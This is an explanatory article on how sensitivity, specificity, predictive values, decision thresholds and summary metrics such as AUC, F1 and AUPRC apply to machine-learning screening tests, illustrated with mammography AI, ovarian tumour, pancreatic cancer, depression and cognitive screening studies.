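# Sensitivity and specificity in machine-learning screening tests, and whether a second test reduces false positives

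## What sensitivity and specificity measure

Sensitivity and specificity are the two standard measures of how well a medical test distinguishes people who have a condition from people who don't. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, so a test with low sensitivity misses cases. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative, so a test with low specificity produces false alarms. Both measures also apply to machine-learning screening tools, in which software trained on past cases calculates a person's risk score from a mammogram, a blood sample or a health record. False alarms are so common in screening that programmes routinely follow a positive result with a second test. How many false alarms the second test removes, and how many real cases it misses, depends on its sensitivity and specificity.

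Screening tests people who have no symptoms, to find a disease early enough for treatment to do more good. Diagnosis usually starts with a person who has a symptom, such as a lump or pain, and wants to know the cause. According to WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022), a screening programme tests thousands of people for roughly every one examined in an early-diagnosis programme, and most of those thousands do not have cancer. The British government's guide *NHS screening explained* compares the test to a sieve. Most people pass through, and those who remain have a higher chance of having the condition and are offered further investigation. A positive screening result is therefore a referral, and any diagnosis comes later.

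### The two-by-two table

Suppose 10,000 people take a screening test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of them have the condition. Of the 100 people with the condition, 90 test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 8,910 test negative and 990 test positive.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests positive | 90 (true positives) | 990 (false positives) | 1,080 |
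| Tests negative | 10 (missed cases, or false negatives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity (90 out of 100) and specificity (8,910 out of 9,900) come from the columns. Someone who has received a result needs the predictive values, which come from the rows. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct, 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are correct, 8,910 out of 8,920, or 99.9%. Eleven out of every twelve people who test positive do not have the condition, even though the test is correct for 90% of people with the condition and 90% of people without it.

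Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish sensitivity and specificity from predictive values by their direction in time. Sensitivity and specificity work backward from the outcome, which is unknown on the day of the test. Predictive values work forward from the test result, so the researchers consider them more relevant in the clinic.

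To fill in the columns, researchers need a way to determine who has the condition, called the reference standard. In cancer screening, it is often a biopsy for people who test positive and a period of follow-up for people who test negative. Older papers use the term "gold standard". According to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, "reference standard" became more common because of doubts about whether the gold standards were themselves valid. Errors in the reference standard place people in the wrong column, which makes every figure calculated from the table inaccurate to some degree.

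### Prevalence and the meaning of a positive result

If the same test is used on 10,000 people of whom 10% have the condition, 900 of the 1,000 cases test positive, and so do 900 of the 9,000 people without it. Sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, but the PPV rises from 8.3% to 50% and the NPV falls from 99.9% to 98.8%, because there are more cases and fewer unaffected people.

Bayes' rule gives the general relation, with prevalence standing for the share of the tested population that has the condition:

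PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At 1% prevalence, the PPV is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%. The second term in the denominator represents false positives. At low prevalence it is much larger than the first, so PPV depends mostly on specificity. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase the PPV only to 9.2%. With sensitivity still at 90%, a PPV of 50% would require a specificity of about 99.1%.

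Clinicians often do the same calculation with likelihood ratios. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). It measures how many times as often a positive result occurs in people with the condition as in people without it. In the example it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The negative likelihood ratio is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity, here 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. At 1% prevalence, the odds before the test are 1 to 99. A positive result raises them to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 8.3%, as before.

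### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A machine-learning model outputs a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which a result counts as positive. Each threshold gives the model one pair of sensitivity and specificity values, called an operating point, and a higher threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity (Takwoingi, Riley and Deeks, 2015, *Meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies in mental health*).

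Van Calster and colleagues work through a real case using ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. A threshold of 10% put 578 women in the high-risk group; 414 of them had cancer and 164 did not. The model missed 20 cancers. From these counts, sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 64%. Discussions with clinicians in several countries had produced a range of defensible thresholds from 5% to 40%, and the model's sensitivity and specificity would differ between the two ends of that range.

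At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 72% in women who already had a tumour and were scheduled for surgery. The PPV was this high largely because nearly half of them had cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where 1% have the disease, it would be below 3%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's sensitivity on the vertical axis against 1 − specificity on the horizontal axis at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The AUC is 0.5 for a model that ranks people no better than chance and 1 for a model that separates the two groups perfectly. For ADNEX, it was 0.91.

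The AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. Calibration is a separate property that describes how well predicted risks match observed frequencies.

A very high AUC does not guarantee a high PPV either. Kohjima, Takami and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for identifying liver and pancreas cancers through comprehensive serum glycopeptide spectra analysis*, trained a neural network on blood markers from 119 patients with pancreatic cancer, 49 with liver cancer and 590 healthy volunteers. The AUC was 0.996. To limit false positives, they set a high threshold, a model output of 0.9, which gave a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 99.94% for pancreatic cancer. But they put the prevalence of pancreatic cancer at 35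 in 100,000 people, and from this they calculated 33 true positives and 62 false positives per 100,000, a PPV of 34.7%.

That PPV is high for such a rare disease, but it depends on a specificity estimated from only 2 false positives among 3,235 results. The researchers pooled those results from repeated random splits of the same few hundred volunteers. A third false positive would have lowered the PPV to about 26%.

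### What false positives and missed cases cost

In England's breast screening programme, about 4% of women are recalled for further investigation after their mammogram, and roughly 77% of those recalled turn out not to have cancer. Long, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results*, put the number of women with such a result at about 65,000 a year. A recall can mean a clinical examination, more mammography and ultrasound, and sometimes a needle biopsy. Long and colleagues interviewed 12 staff at one screening unit, where specialist nurses ask each recalled woman to rate her anxiety from 1 to 5. One nurse did not think anyone had ever given a score below 3. Questionnaire studies that Long and colleagues cite found that some women were still worried up to three years after the all-clear.

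Because people attend screening repeatedly, a small risk of a false positive at each visit adds up. About 2.5% of women in Europe receive a false positive from a single mammography screening, compared with about 11% in the United States, according to *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result*. Even at the European rate, around one woman in five has at least one false positive in ten screenings.

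A false positive may also discourage people from returning for screening, although estimates of the effect vary widely. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites an analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings in which 77% of women returned after a true negative result, but only 61% after a false positive that led to short-interval follow-up. Other population data in the review show rescreening falling by only about 3%.

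Missed cases are far fewer than false positives, but usually more serious for the patient. A negative result is reassuring, and WHO warns that patients and doctors may then ignore important symptoms, which delays the diagnosis. In the ovarian example, a woman whose cancer is missed could have conservative surgery when she needs a more extensive operation.

The two-by-two table leaves out a further harm, overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have troubled the person. The table counts these cancers as true positives. WHO reproduces an expert estimate that for every 200 women in England who attend screening every three years from age 50 up to their 71st birthday, screening saves about one life, and about three women are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have become life-threatening. A gain in sensitivity is worth less if it consists largely of such cancers.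 According to the *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022), sensitivity alone is not enough to judge AI systems that examine mammograms, and reviewers also need to know what spectrum of disease the systems detect.

### Milder and more severe disease

In practice, sensitivity and specificity vary with the people who take the test, although the arithmetic above held them fixed while prevalence changed. Introductory accounts commonly make the same simplification. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, describes the two measures as "generally considered stable for a given test". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why they vary in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, every test has some error,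 and the people a test misclassifies are mostly close to the dividing line. The test therefore performs worse in populations with more of these borderline cases.

A test's sensitivity can depend on who is tested. A hypothetical pregnancy test would look excellent at an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either definitely pregnant or a friend or relative who very likely is not. In the wider community, some women would be in the earliest stages of pregnancy, and the test would miss more of them. Specificity varies with the other illnesses that people without the target disease have. For example, B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, can also be raised in kidney failure.

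Usher-Smith and colleagues also show how this affects predictive values, using an invented test for bacterial infection in patients with sore throats and similar complaints. The test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study comparing 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, but 72% and 92%, respectively, in a study of the general population. For a family doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection, the hospital figures imply a PPV of 78% and the population figures a PPV of 50%. Bayes' rule does not correct this difference, because it adjusts for prevalence but takes sensitivity and specificity as given.

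In simulations, a test typically loses sensitivity and gains specificity when it moves from a clinic where the disease is common to a population where it is rare. But both can fall if the original study drew its patients and healthy controls from separate places, because that design leaves out most borderline cases.

This doubt applies to the pancreatic cancer test. Kohjima and colleagues compared newly diagnosed patients, whose average age was 66, with healthy volunteers, whose average age was 48. A screening programme would presumably test older people, many with other illnesses, to find cancers that had not yet caused symptoms. The score separated early-stage pancreatic cancer from healthy volunteers about as well as it separated all stages together, which is some evidence against a large loss of sensitivity. But the early-stage patients had also already been diagnosed, and only 16 of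 the 119 patients were at stage I. Kohjima and colleagues call for a prospective study to establish whether the test can find cancer in people without symptoms.

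## How the decision threshold moves the two error rates

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more cases. How many more cases it misses for each false positive avoided depends on how much the scores of people with and without the condition overlap. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 in people without the condition and 2 in people with it. As before, 10,000 people take the test and 1% of them have the condition.

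At a threshold t, specificity is Φ(t) and sensitivity is Φ(2 − t), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A threshold of 1.5, for example, gives a specificity of Φ(1.5), or 93.3%, so 6.7% of the 9,900 healthy people get a false positive. Sensitivity is Φ(0.5), or 69%.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False positives (about) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
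| 0.5 | 93% | 69% | 7 | 3,054 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 16 | 1,571 | 5.1% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 93% | 31 | 661 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 98% | 50 | 225 | 18.2% |

As the threshold falls, each additional case detected comes with more false positives. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 detects 19 more cases and adds 436 false positives, about 23 per additional case. This ratio rises to about 61 between 1.5 and 1, and to about 160 between 1 and 0.5, because few of the remaining cases have scores that low, whereas healthy people's scores are densest around 0.

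All four rows describe the same model, which has an AUC of Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, regardless of the threshold. This value comes from formulas for two normal curves of equal width, which Zhang (2026) derives for use in drug discovery in *Hit Selection Using SSMD-Based Machine Learning Performance Metrics in High-Throughput Screening Assays*.

A commercial mammography system showed the same pattern in real data when Milch and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran it on 26,693 digital mammograms, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025). The software sorts examinations into low, intermediate and elevated risk, which gives two thresholds. When only elevated risk counted as positive, sensitivity was 74.4% and the recall rate was 14.0%. When intermediate risk counted too, sensitivity rose to 94.0% and the recall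 rate to 41.8%. The published percentages imply that roughly 0.5% to 0.7% of the examinations were of women who had cancer. On that estimate, using the lower threshold detected about 30 more cancers and led to about 7,400 more recalls, or 200 to 300 more recalls per additional cancer.

The radiologists who originally read these mammograms had a sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity of 93.3%. At its stricter threshold, the software was worse on both measures, with a specificity of 86.3%. Raising the threshold further could only have lowered its sensitivity, so no threshold would have matched the radiologists on both.

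The comparison probably favours the radiologists, though, because the study counted only cancers diagnosed within a year of screening, and most of those were found because a radiologist had recalled the woman. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, measured this effect in Swedish data. Radiologists' sensitivity was 93% with one year of follow-up but 54% with three, and three AI systems performed about as well as the radiologists only with three years of follow-up.

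### Rules for choosing a threshold

The most common statistical rule for choosing a threshold is to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index is 0 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect test. In the two-curve example, it peaks at 0.68 when the threshold is 1, halfway between the two means. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (2025) lists several other criteria, such as the point on the ROC curve closest to the top-left corner, or the largest product of sensitivity and specificity. In this symmetrical example, both also give a threshold of 1.

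None of these criteria uses prevalence or how much each error matters, but maximising the Youden index still gives the two errors different weights. It minimises the share of cases missed plus the share of healthy people who test positive. With 100 cases and 9,900 healthy people, one missed case adds 1/100 to that sum and one false positive adds 1/9,900, so a missed case counts 99 times as much. At 10% prevalence it would count only 9 times as much, with the threshold unchanged. Either ratio might be reasonable for some disease, but only by coincidence, because the ratio depends on prevalence and not on the consequences of the errors.

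A second approach is to fix a minimum sensitivity and accept however many false positives result. This suits conditions for which missing a case is very dangerous and the next test is cheap and harmless. In the example, 90% sensitivity requires a threshold of 0.72 and produces about 2,340 false positives. Raising sensitivity to 95% finds five more cases and adds more than 1,200 false positives. Yala and colleagues used an extreme version of this rule in one of the 13 mammography studies reviewed by Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. They set the threshold at the lowest score of any cancer that radiologists had detected in the validation data, so it depended on a single woman's mammogram.

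Fixing a minimum specificity instead makes sense when the condition is rare and follow-up is invasive or expensive, as with Galleri, a blood test for many cancers. In the example, a specificity of 99% produces only 99 false positives, but sensitivity falls to 37%.

Small differences between these targets can affect screening results. In a Danish study in the same review, Elhakim and colleagues used one threshold to match human readers' sensitivity (9.57 on a scale that ends at 10) and another to match their specificity (9.71). With the AI system as second reader and a person to settle disagreements, the lower threshold led to 5.53 detected cancers per 1,000 screenings and a recall rate of 3.36%. The higher threshold led to 5.13 detected cancers per 1,000 screenings and a recall rate of 2.71%.

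Capacity can also determine the threshold. If a clinic can examine 500 of the 10,000 people, the threshold in the example has to be about 1.7, and the 500 include 62 of the 100 cases. Marinovich and colleagues, in an Australian study that Sossavi and colleagues include, set their threshold in a similar way, so that about 4% of mammograms would count as positive. This keeps the workload manageable, but it is appropriate only if the existing capacity is about right. If the condition became twice as common, a clinic with 500 places would have to raise the threshold even though more people needed a second test.

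The cost rule starts from the consequences of each error. Let C_FP be the harm of a false positive compared with a correct negative result, and C_FN the harm of a missed case compared with a correct positive one. For a person whose risk is p, a positive result has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is wrong with probability 1 − p. A negative result has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The positive result is the cheaper choice when

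(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, t is 1/51, or about 2%, which is the same as odds of 1 to 50. In the example, the odds of having the condition at a score of x are (1/99) × e^(2x − 2), where 1/99 comes from the prevalence and the rest is the ratio of the two curves' heights. These odds reach 1 to 50 at a score of 1.34, which is therefore the threshold. Sensitivity there is 74%, and about 890 healthy people test positive. If each missed case counts as 50 false positives, the total harm is equivalent to about 2,170 false positives, compared with about 2,360 at the Youden threshold.

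The rule can also be applied in reverse to find the value judgement behind an existing threshold. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the 10% threshold implies that missing a cancer is 9 times as bad as a false positive. Clinicians considered thresholds from 5% to 40% defensible, which correspond to ratios from 19 down to 1.5. Net benefit, a measure for comparing tests, uses the same ratio to weight false positives.

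The main assumption is that the risks are calibrated. If a model's stated risks were twice the true ones, which can happen when developers give rare cases extra weight in training, a 2% threshold would correspond to a true risk of about 1%. In the example, that is a score of 1, so the test would produce 1,571 false positives instead of 890. The rule also requires measuring both harms on one scale and assumes that each is equally bad for everyone. People may disagree about how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one late diagnosis, but the other methods also imply an answer, though less explicitly.

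### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Researchers often choose the threshold that performs best in a set of patients and then report sensitivity and specificity for the same patients. On average, these figures overstate the test's performance. Chance makes some thresholds look better in a sample than they really are, and choosing the best-looking threshold tends to select one of these.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the effect with real data. The questionnaire (PHQ-9) has nine questions about symptoms of depression. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, 10% of whom had major depression, and treated the pool as the whole population. In that population, the Youden index was highest when scores of 8 or more counted as positive, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a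 specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and found the best cut-off in each sample.

In samples of 100 people, the chosen cut-off ranged from 2 to 21, and it was 8 in only 17% of them. Sensitivity was overestimated by an average of 6.4 percentage points. With 1,000 people per sample, the cut-off ranged from 5 to 11 and the average overestimate fell to 1.8 points. Specificity was within about one point of the truth at both sample sizes, presumably because each sample contained many more people without depression than with it. A sample of 100 has about ten people with depression, so each one changes the sensitivity by about ten points.

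When Levis and colleagues fixed the cut-off at 8 in advance, the average bias almost disappeared, even in small samples. But sensitivity was still too high on average in the samples where 8 was selected from the data. The bias therefore comes from selecting the cut-off this way, even when the result is the right one.

This also casts doubt on claims that a particular group of patients needs its own cut-off. All the samples came from one population, so the differences between their cut-offs were due to chance alone. The studies in the pool had a median of 194 participants and 28 cases. In a separate review that Levis and colleagues cite, 76% of 172 depression-screening studies found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended using the cut-off they had found.

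To avoid tuning the threshold on the test data, researchers can choose it on one group of people and measure its performance on another. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), a study of Google's mammography AI, the developer chose each screening centre's threshold using 10,000 cases from that centre, and the researchers excluded those women from the evaluation. Mammography research seems to make this error less often than depression research. Sossavi and colleagues found that only one of the 13 studies they reviewed, by Seker and colleagues, had tuned its threshold on the test data.

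### Why a threshold can fail at another site

A threshold that performs well on new patients at one hospital may perform poorly at another. Suppose that, in the two-curve example, a new scanner adds 0.5 to everyone's score. The ranking of people and the AUC stay the same, but a threshold of 1.5 now gives the same results as a threshold of 1 did before. Sensitivity rises from 69% to 84%, and false positives rise from 661 to 1,571. A clinic that had planned for 730 positive results would get about 1,655.

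Real scanners can cause shifts of this kind. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied one commercial AI system to 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median score was 10 for Siemens machines, 8 for GE and 3 for Philips. A single threshold of 23, chosen by the Youden index, flagged 23.5% of the Siemens mammograms but only 5.0% of those from Philips machines. Sensitivity was 65.7% on the Philips machines, compared with 90.5% on each of the other two makes.

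Using a separate threshold for each manufacturer's machines (37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips) reduced the overall share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly raised sensitivity. Sensitivity on the Philips machines rose only to 77.1%, well below the 94.3% that two radiologists had achieved there. Blum and colleagues suspect that the system had seen too few Philips images in training, and suggest that programmes may have to stop using AI on some machines. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which included only 35 cancers from Philips machines and 21 from GE machines, so the gain may be partly due to chance.

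Schurz and colleagues simulated mismatched thresholds for three AI systems. They set each threshold on one group of women to match the radiologists' cancer detection rate, then applied it to a different group. Thresholds set on GE images increased the false-positive rate on Philips images by between 63% and 442%. Applying thresholds set on Philips images to GE images reduced false positives by 39% to 78%, but also reduced the number of cancers detected by 13% to 33%. The systems were also less accurate in younger women, and thresholds set on women aged 40 to 49 more than doubled the false-positive rate when applied to all ages.

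Philips machines needed a lower threshold than GE machines in Switzerland but a higher one in Sweden. The two teams used different AI systems and different rules for choosing thresholds, so a threshold correction for a make of scanner probably does not carry over from one AI product to another.

Even at a single site, a software upgrade can make a threshold unsuitable. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a regional programme in the UK where the vendor's preset threshold would have produced a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration reduced the rate to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it.

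Recalibration is not always practical. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested an AI system on 10,889 women in Aberdeen. The vendor advised recalibrating it first, but there was no time to do this and obtain the approvals. The team instead used thresholds from earlier data at the same site and postponed all changes to the machines during the study. The AI system still flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in the earlier data. The difference could be due to chance or to a software change on the machines before the study began.

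Thresholds based on predicted risk can also fail if the model gradually loses its calibration (calibration drift). If a rare condition becomes twice as common and nobody updates the model, its predicted risks will be about half the true ones. A 2% threshold would then give a negative result to people whose true risk is almost 4%.

Adjusting the threshold cannot make up for a model that no longer ranks people well. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* (2026) reports that the models' AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 when researchers applied them to mammograms from other countries and scanners, and that sensitivity at 95% specificity fell by 20 to 36 percentage points.

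### Google's NHS deployment

Google's mammography system had a threshold problem of this sort when it went live in London, although its ranking remained good. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a first test on historical mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. The researchers used separate data to choose a threshold for each service that made sensitivity as high as the local workload allowed. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities are low because the researchers counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the mammogram.

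Between November 2023 and February 2024, the AI system then read new mammograms from 9,266 women at two of the services, without influencing their care. The initial thresholds came from data that were about eight years old. After about two weeks, the system's recall rate was more than twice the first reader's at both services, and the team raised the thresholds.

| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
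|---|---|---|
| Service 1, initial threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, initial threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

The team had to use the recall rate as a substitute for accuracy because it was too early to know which women had cancer. The target was a recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. The team also wanted the predicted share of cases going to arbitration, where a panel settles disagreements between readers, to stay below 2.5 times the usual level. After one adjustment, Service 1 just met the recall target, but Service 2's recall rate was still more than 5 points above the first reader's.

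The per-breast AUC was 0.98 in both the historical and the live data. The system still ranked mammograms as well as before, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Kelly and colleagues attribute this partly to newer equipment. In the historical data, the system had recalled 10.9% of women on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% on an older one. Human readers' specificity had also risen since 2016, particularly at service 2, which widened the gap between them and the AI system.

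*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the project, calls for local calibration of thresholds and continuous monitoring. The London data suggest that monitoring will be difficult. Recall rates varied considerably from week to week, and a rise can mean that the scores have shifted or that more of the women have cancer. Cancer was more common among women screened after the adjustment than before it. Screening detected cancer in only 73 women in the whole live study, and the three-month follow-up was too short to find most of the cancers that appear between screenings. The team could therefore see within weeks that the new thresholds reduced recalls, but not how many cancers those thresholds would miss.

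## Why overall accuracy hides missed cases and false alarms

Accuracy is the share of all test results that are correct. Among n people, the correct results are the true positives, n × prevalence × sensitivity, and the true negatives, n × (1 − prevalence) × specificity. Adding them and dividing by n gives

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and the weights depend on prevalence. At 1% prevalence, specificity counts 99 times as much as sensitivity. A rule that calls everyone negative has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so it is 99% accurate. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is only 90% accurate, although it finds 90 of every 100 cases and the rule finds none.

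In the two-curve example from the previous section, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 increases accuracy from about 69% to 97%, but the test then misses 50 of the 100 cases instead of 7. Accuracy peaks at 99.05% at a threshold of about 3.3, where the test misses 90 cases.

If most of the people tested have the condition, accuracy hides false alarms instead. At 75% prevalence, calling everyone positive is 75% accurate.

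### A cognitive test with 76% accuracy

Howard, Johnson and colleagues (2025) evaluated an online screening test called RoCA in *The Rapid Online Cognitive Assessment for the Detection of Neurocognitive Disorder*. Patients copy two figures and draw a clock, and a neural network scores the drawings out of 8 points. The study had 46 patients from neurology clinics. Established paper tests, which served as the reference standard, classified 17 of them as cognitively impaired.

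The abstract reports an AUC of 0.81 and a sensitivity of 94%, and the main text adds an accuracy of 76% and an NPV of 95%. Specificity and PPV are in a supplementary table, because Howard and colleagues consider them "not directly related to the screening ability". The accuracy formula recovers the specificity anyway. Prevalence in the study was 17/46, or 37%, so

specificity = (0.76 − 0.37 × 0.94) / 0.63 ≈ 0.65

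The counts in one of the paper's figures agree. Of the 29 unimpaired patients, 19 tested negative and 10 tested positive. The same figure gives a "false positive rate" of 38%, but that is the share of positive results that were wrong (10 of 26). The share of unimpaired patients who tested positive was 34% (10 of 29).

RoCA's PPV was 62% in these clinics, but with the same sensitivity and specificity it would be about 23% in a population where 10% are impaired. Howard and colleagues recommend following RoCA with a second, more specific test, so it makes sense to prioritize high sensitivity in the first. But the first test's specificity determines how many unimpaired people need the second, and with RoCA about a third would. The study may also overstate RoCA's performance, because the researchers used the Youden index to choose the threshold on the same 46 patients they used to evaluate it.

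### Other measures at a single threshold

Several other measures also reduce the two-by-two table to one number. The table below applies them to the two-curve example, with 10,000 people and 100 cases. Net benefit, explained later, is calculated here on the assumption that a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false positive.

| Threshold | Missed cases | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC | Net benefit (cases per 10,000 people) |
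|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 69.4% | 81% | 0.06 | 0.13 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 | 84.1% | 84% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 53 |
| 1.5 | 31 | 93.1% | 81% | 0.17 | 0.24 | 56 |
| 2 | 50 | 97.2% | 74% | 0.27 | 0.29 | 45 |
| 2.5 | 69 | 98.7% | 65% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 30 |
| Everyone negative | 100 | 99.0% | 50% | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Balanced accuracy is (sensitivity + specificity) / 2. It does not depend directly on prevalence, and calling everyone negative scores only 50%, so it helps reveal when a model fails to detect a rare condition. But it always ranks thresholds in the same order as the Youden index, and neither measure accounts for how much harm each type of error does.

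The F1 score combines PPV and sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and missed cases. The formula leaves out true negatives, which in a screening test are the healthy people who test negative. It therefore suits tasks where true negatives cannot be counted, such as marking suspicious spots on an image.

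Al Kafi, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EMFE*, trained a model to recognise malaria-infected red blood cells and then tested it on images with artificially reduced contrast. The model classified almost every cell as infected, so specificity fell to 0.4%. F1 was still 0.68, because about half the cells were infected and the model detected all of them.

F1 also depends on which class is called positive. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the same counts give an F1 of 0.82 when malignant tumours are the positive class and 0.76 when benign tumours are. In the two-curve example, F1 is highest at a threshold of about 2.5, where the test misses 69 of the 100 cases. The predicted risk at that score is about 17%, so choosing that threshold means treating a missed case as only about 5 times as bad as a false positive.

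The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the test results and people's true status. With TN for true negatives, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one no better than chance. It uses all four cells of the table, and some researchers consider it the most comprehensive of these measures. But a value such as 0.29 has no obvious meaning for a patient or a clinic. MCC also depends on prevalence and doesn't account for the harm each error does. In the example, it too peaks at a threshold of about 2.5.

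Van Calster and colleagues also object that all these measures can give a better score to a model whose predicted risks are wrong. In the women they studied, 23% more had cancer than ADNEX predicted. Recalibrating the model raised its predicted risks and brought them closer to the truth. As expected, sensitivity then rose and specificity fell at the 10% threshold, but accuracy, F1 and MCC all got worse. A researcher who used any of those three to choose between the two versions would have kept the miscalibrated one.

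### The dispute over precision–recall curves

The AUC requires no threshold and does not depend on prevalence, so it is useful for comparing models before anyone has decided how to use them. But it does not show how many errors a model makes at the threshold a clinic adopts.

The precision–recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity at every threshold. The area under it (AUPRC), which researchers often estimate with average precision, does depend on prevalence. A test that ranks people at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence. In the example, the same test has an AUPRC of about 0.27 when 1% of people have the condition and about 0.67 when 10% do.

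Many machine-learning researchers prefer this curve for rare conditions. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots can mislead readers who misinterpret specificity. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) similarly argues that the false-positive rate can be low even when false positives are numerous, because it is a share of all healthy people. At a threshold of 2 in the example, the rate is only 2.3%, but there are 225 false positives and 50 true positives.

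McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, rejected the general claim that AUPRC is better when a condition is rare. They showed how the two areas treat false positives differently. Suppose that each case's score serves in turn as the threshold, and E is the average over all cases. Then

AUC = 1 − E[false-positive rate]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × E[false-positive rate / share of all people testing positive]

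AUPRC gives errors at high thresholds more weight because it divides by the share of people who test positive, which is small there. In the example, 2.8% of people test positive at a threshold of 2 and 31% at 0.5, so errors at 2 get about 11 times as much weight. If a healthy person ranks immediately above a case, swapping the two always raises the AUC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more when their scores are high.

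Whether that is desirable depends on what the model is for. A drug company that can afford to test only a few molecules needs the top of the ranking to be right. In cancer screening, the serious errors are cases with low scores, so McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC. The example supports their recommendation because about two-thirds of the AUPRC at 1% prevalence comes from thresholds above 2.5, where the test misses at least 69 of the 100 cases.

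AUPRC can also favour groups in which the condition is more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly picked the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. When they used AUPRC to pick, the ranking improved in the 5% group but worsened in the 1% group, whereas using AUC improved it in both. The effect was weaker in real data, and results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence.

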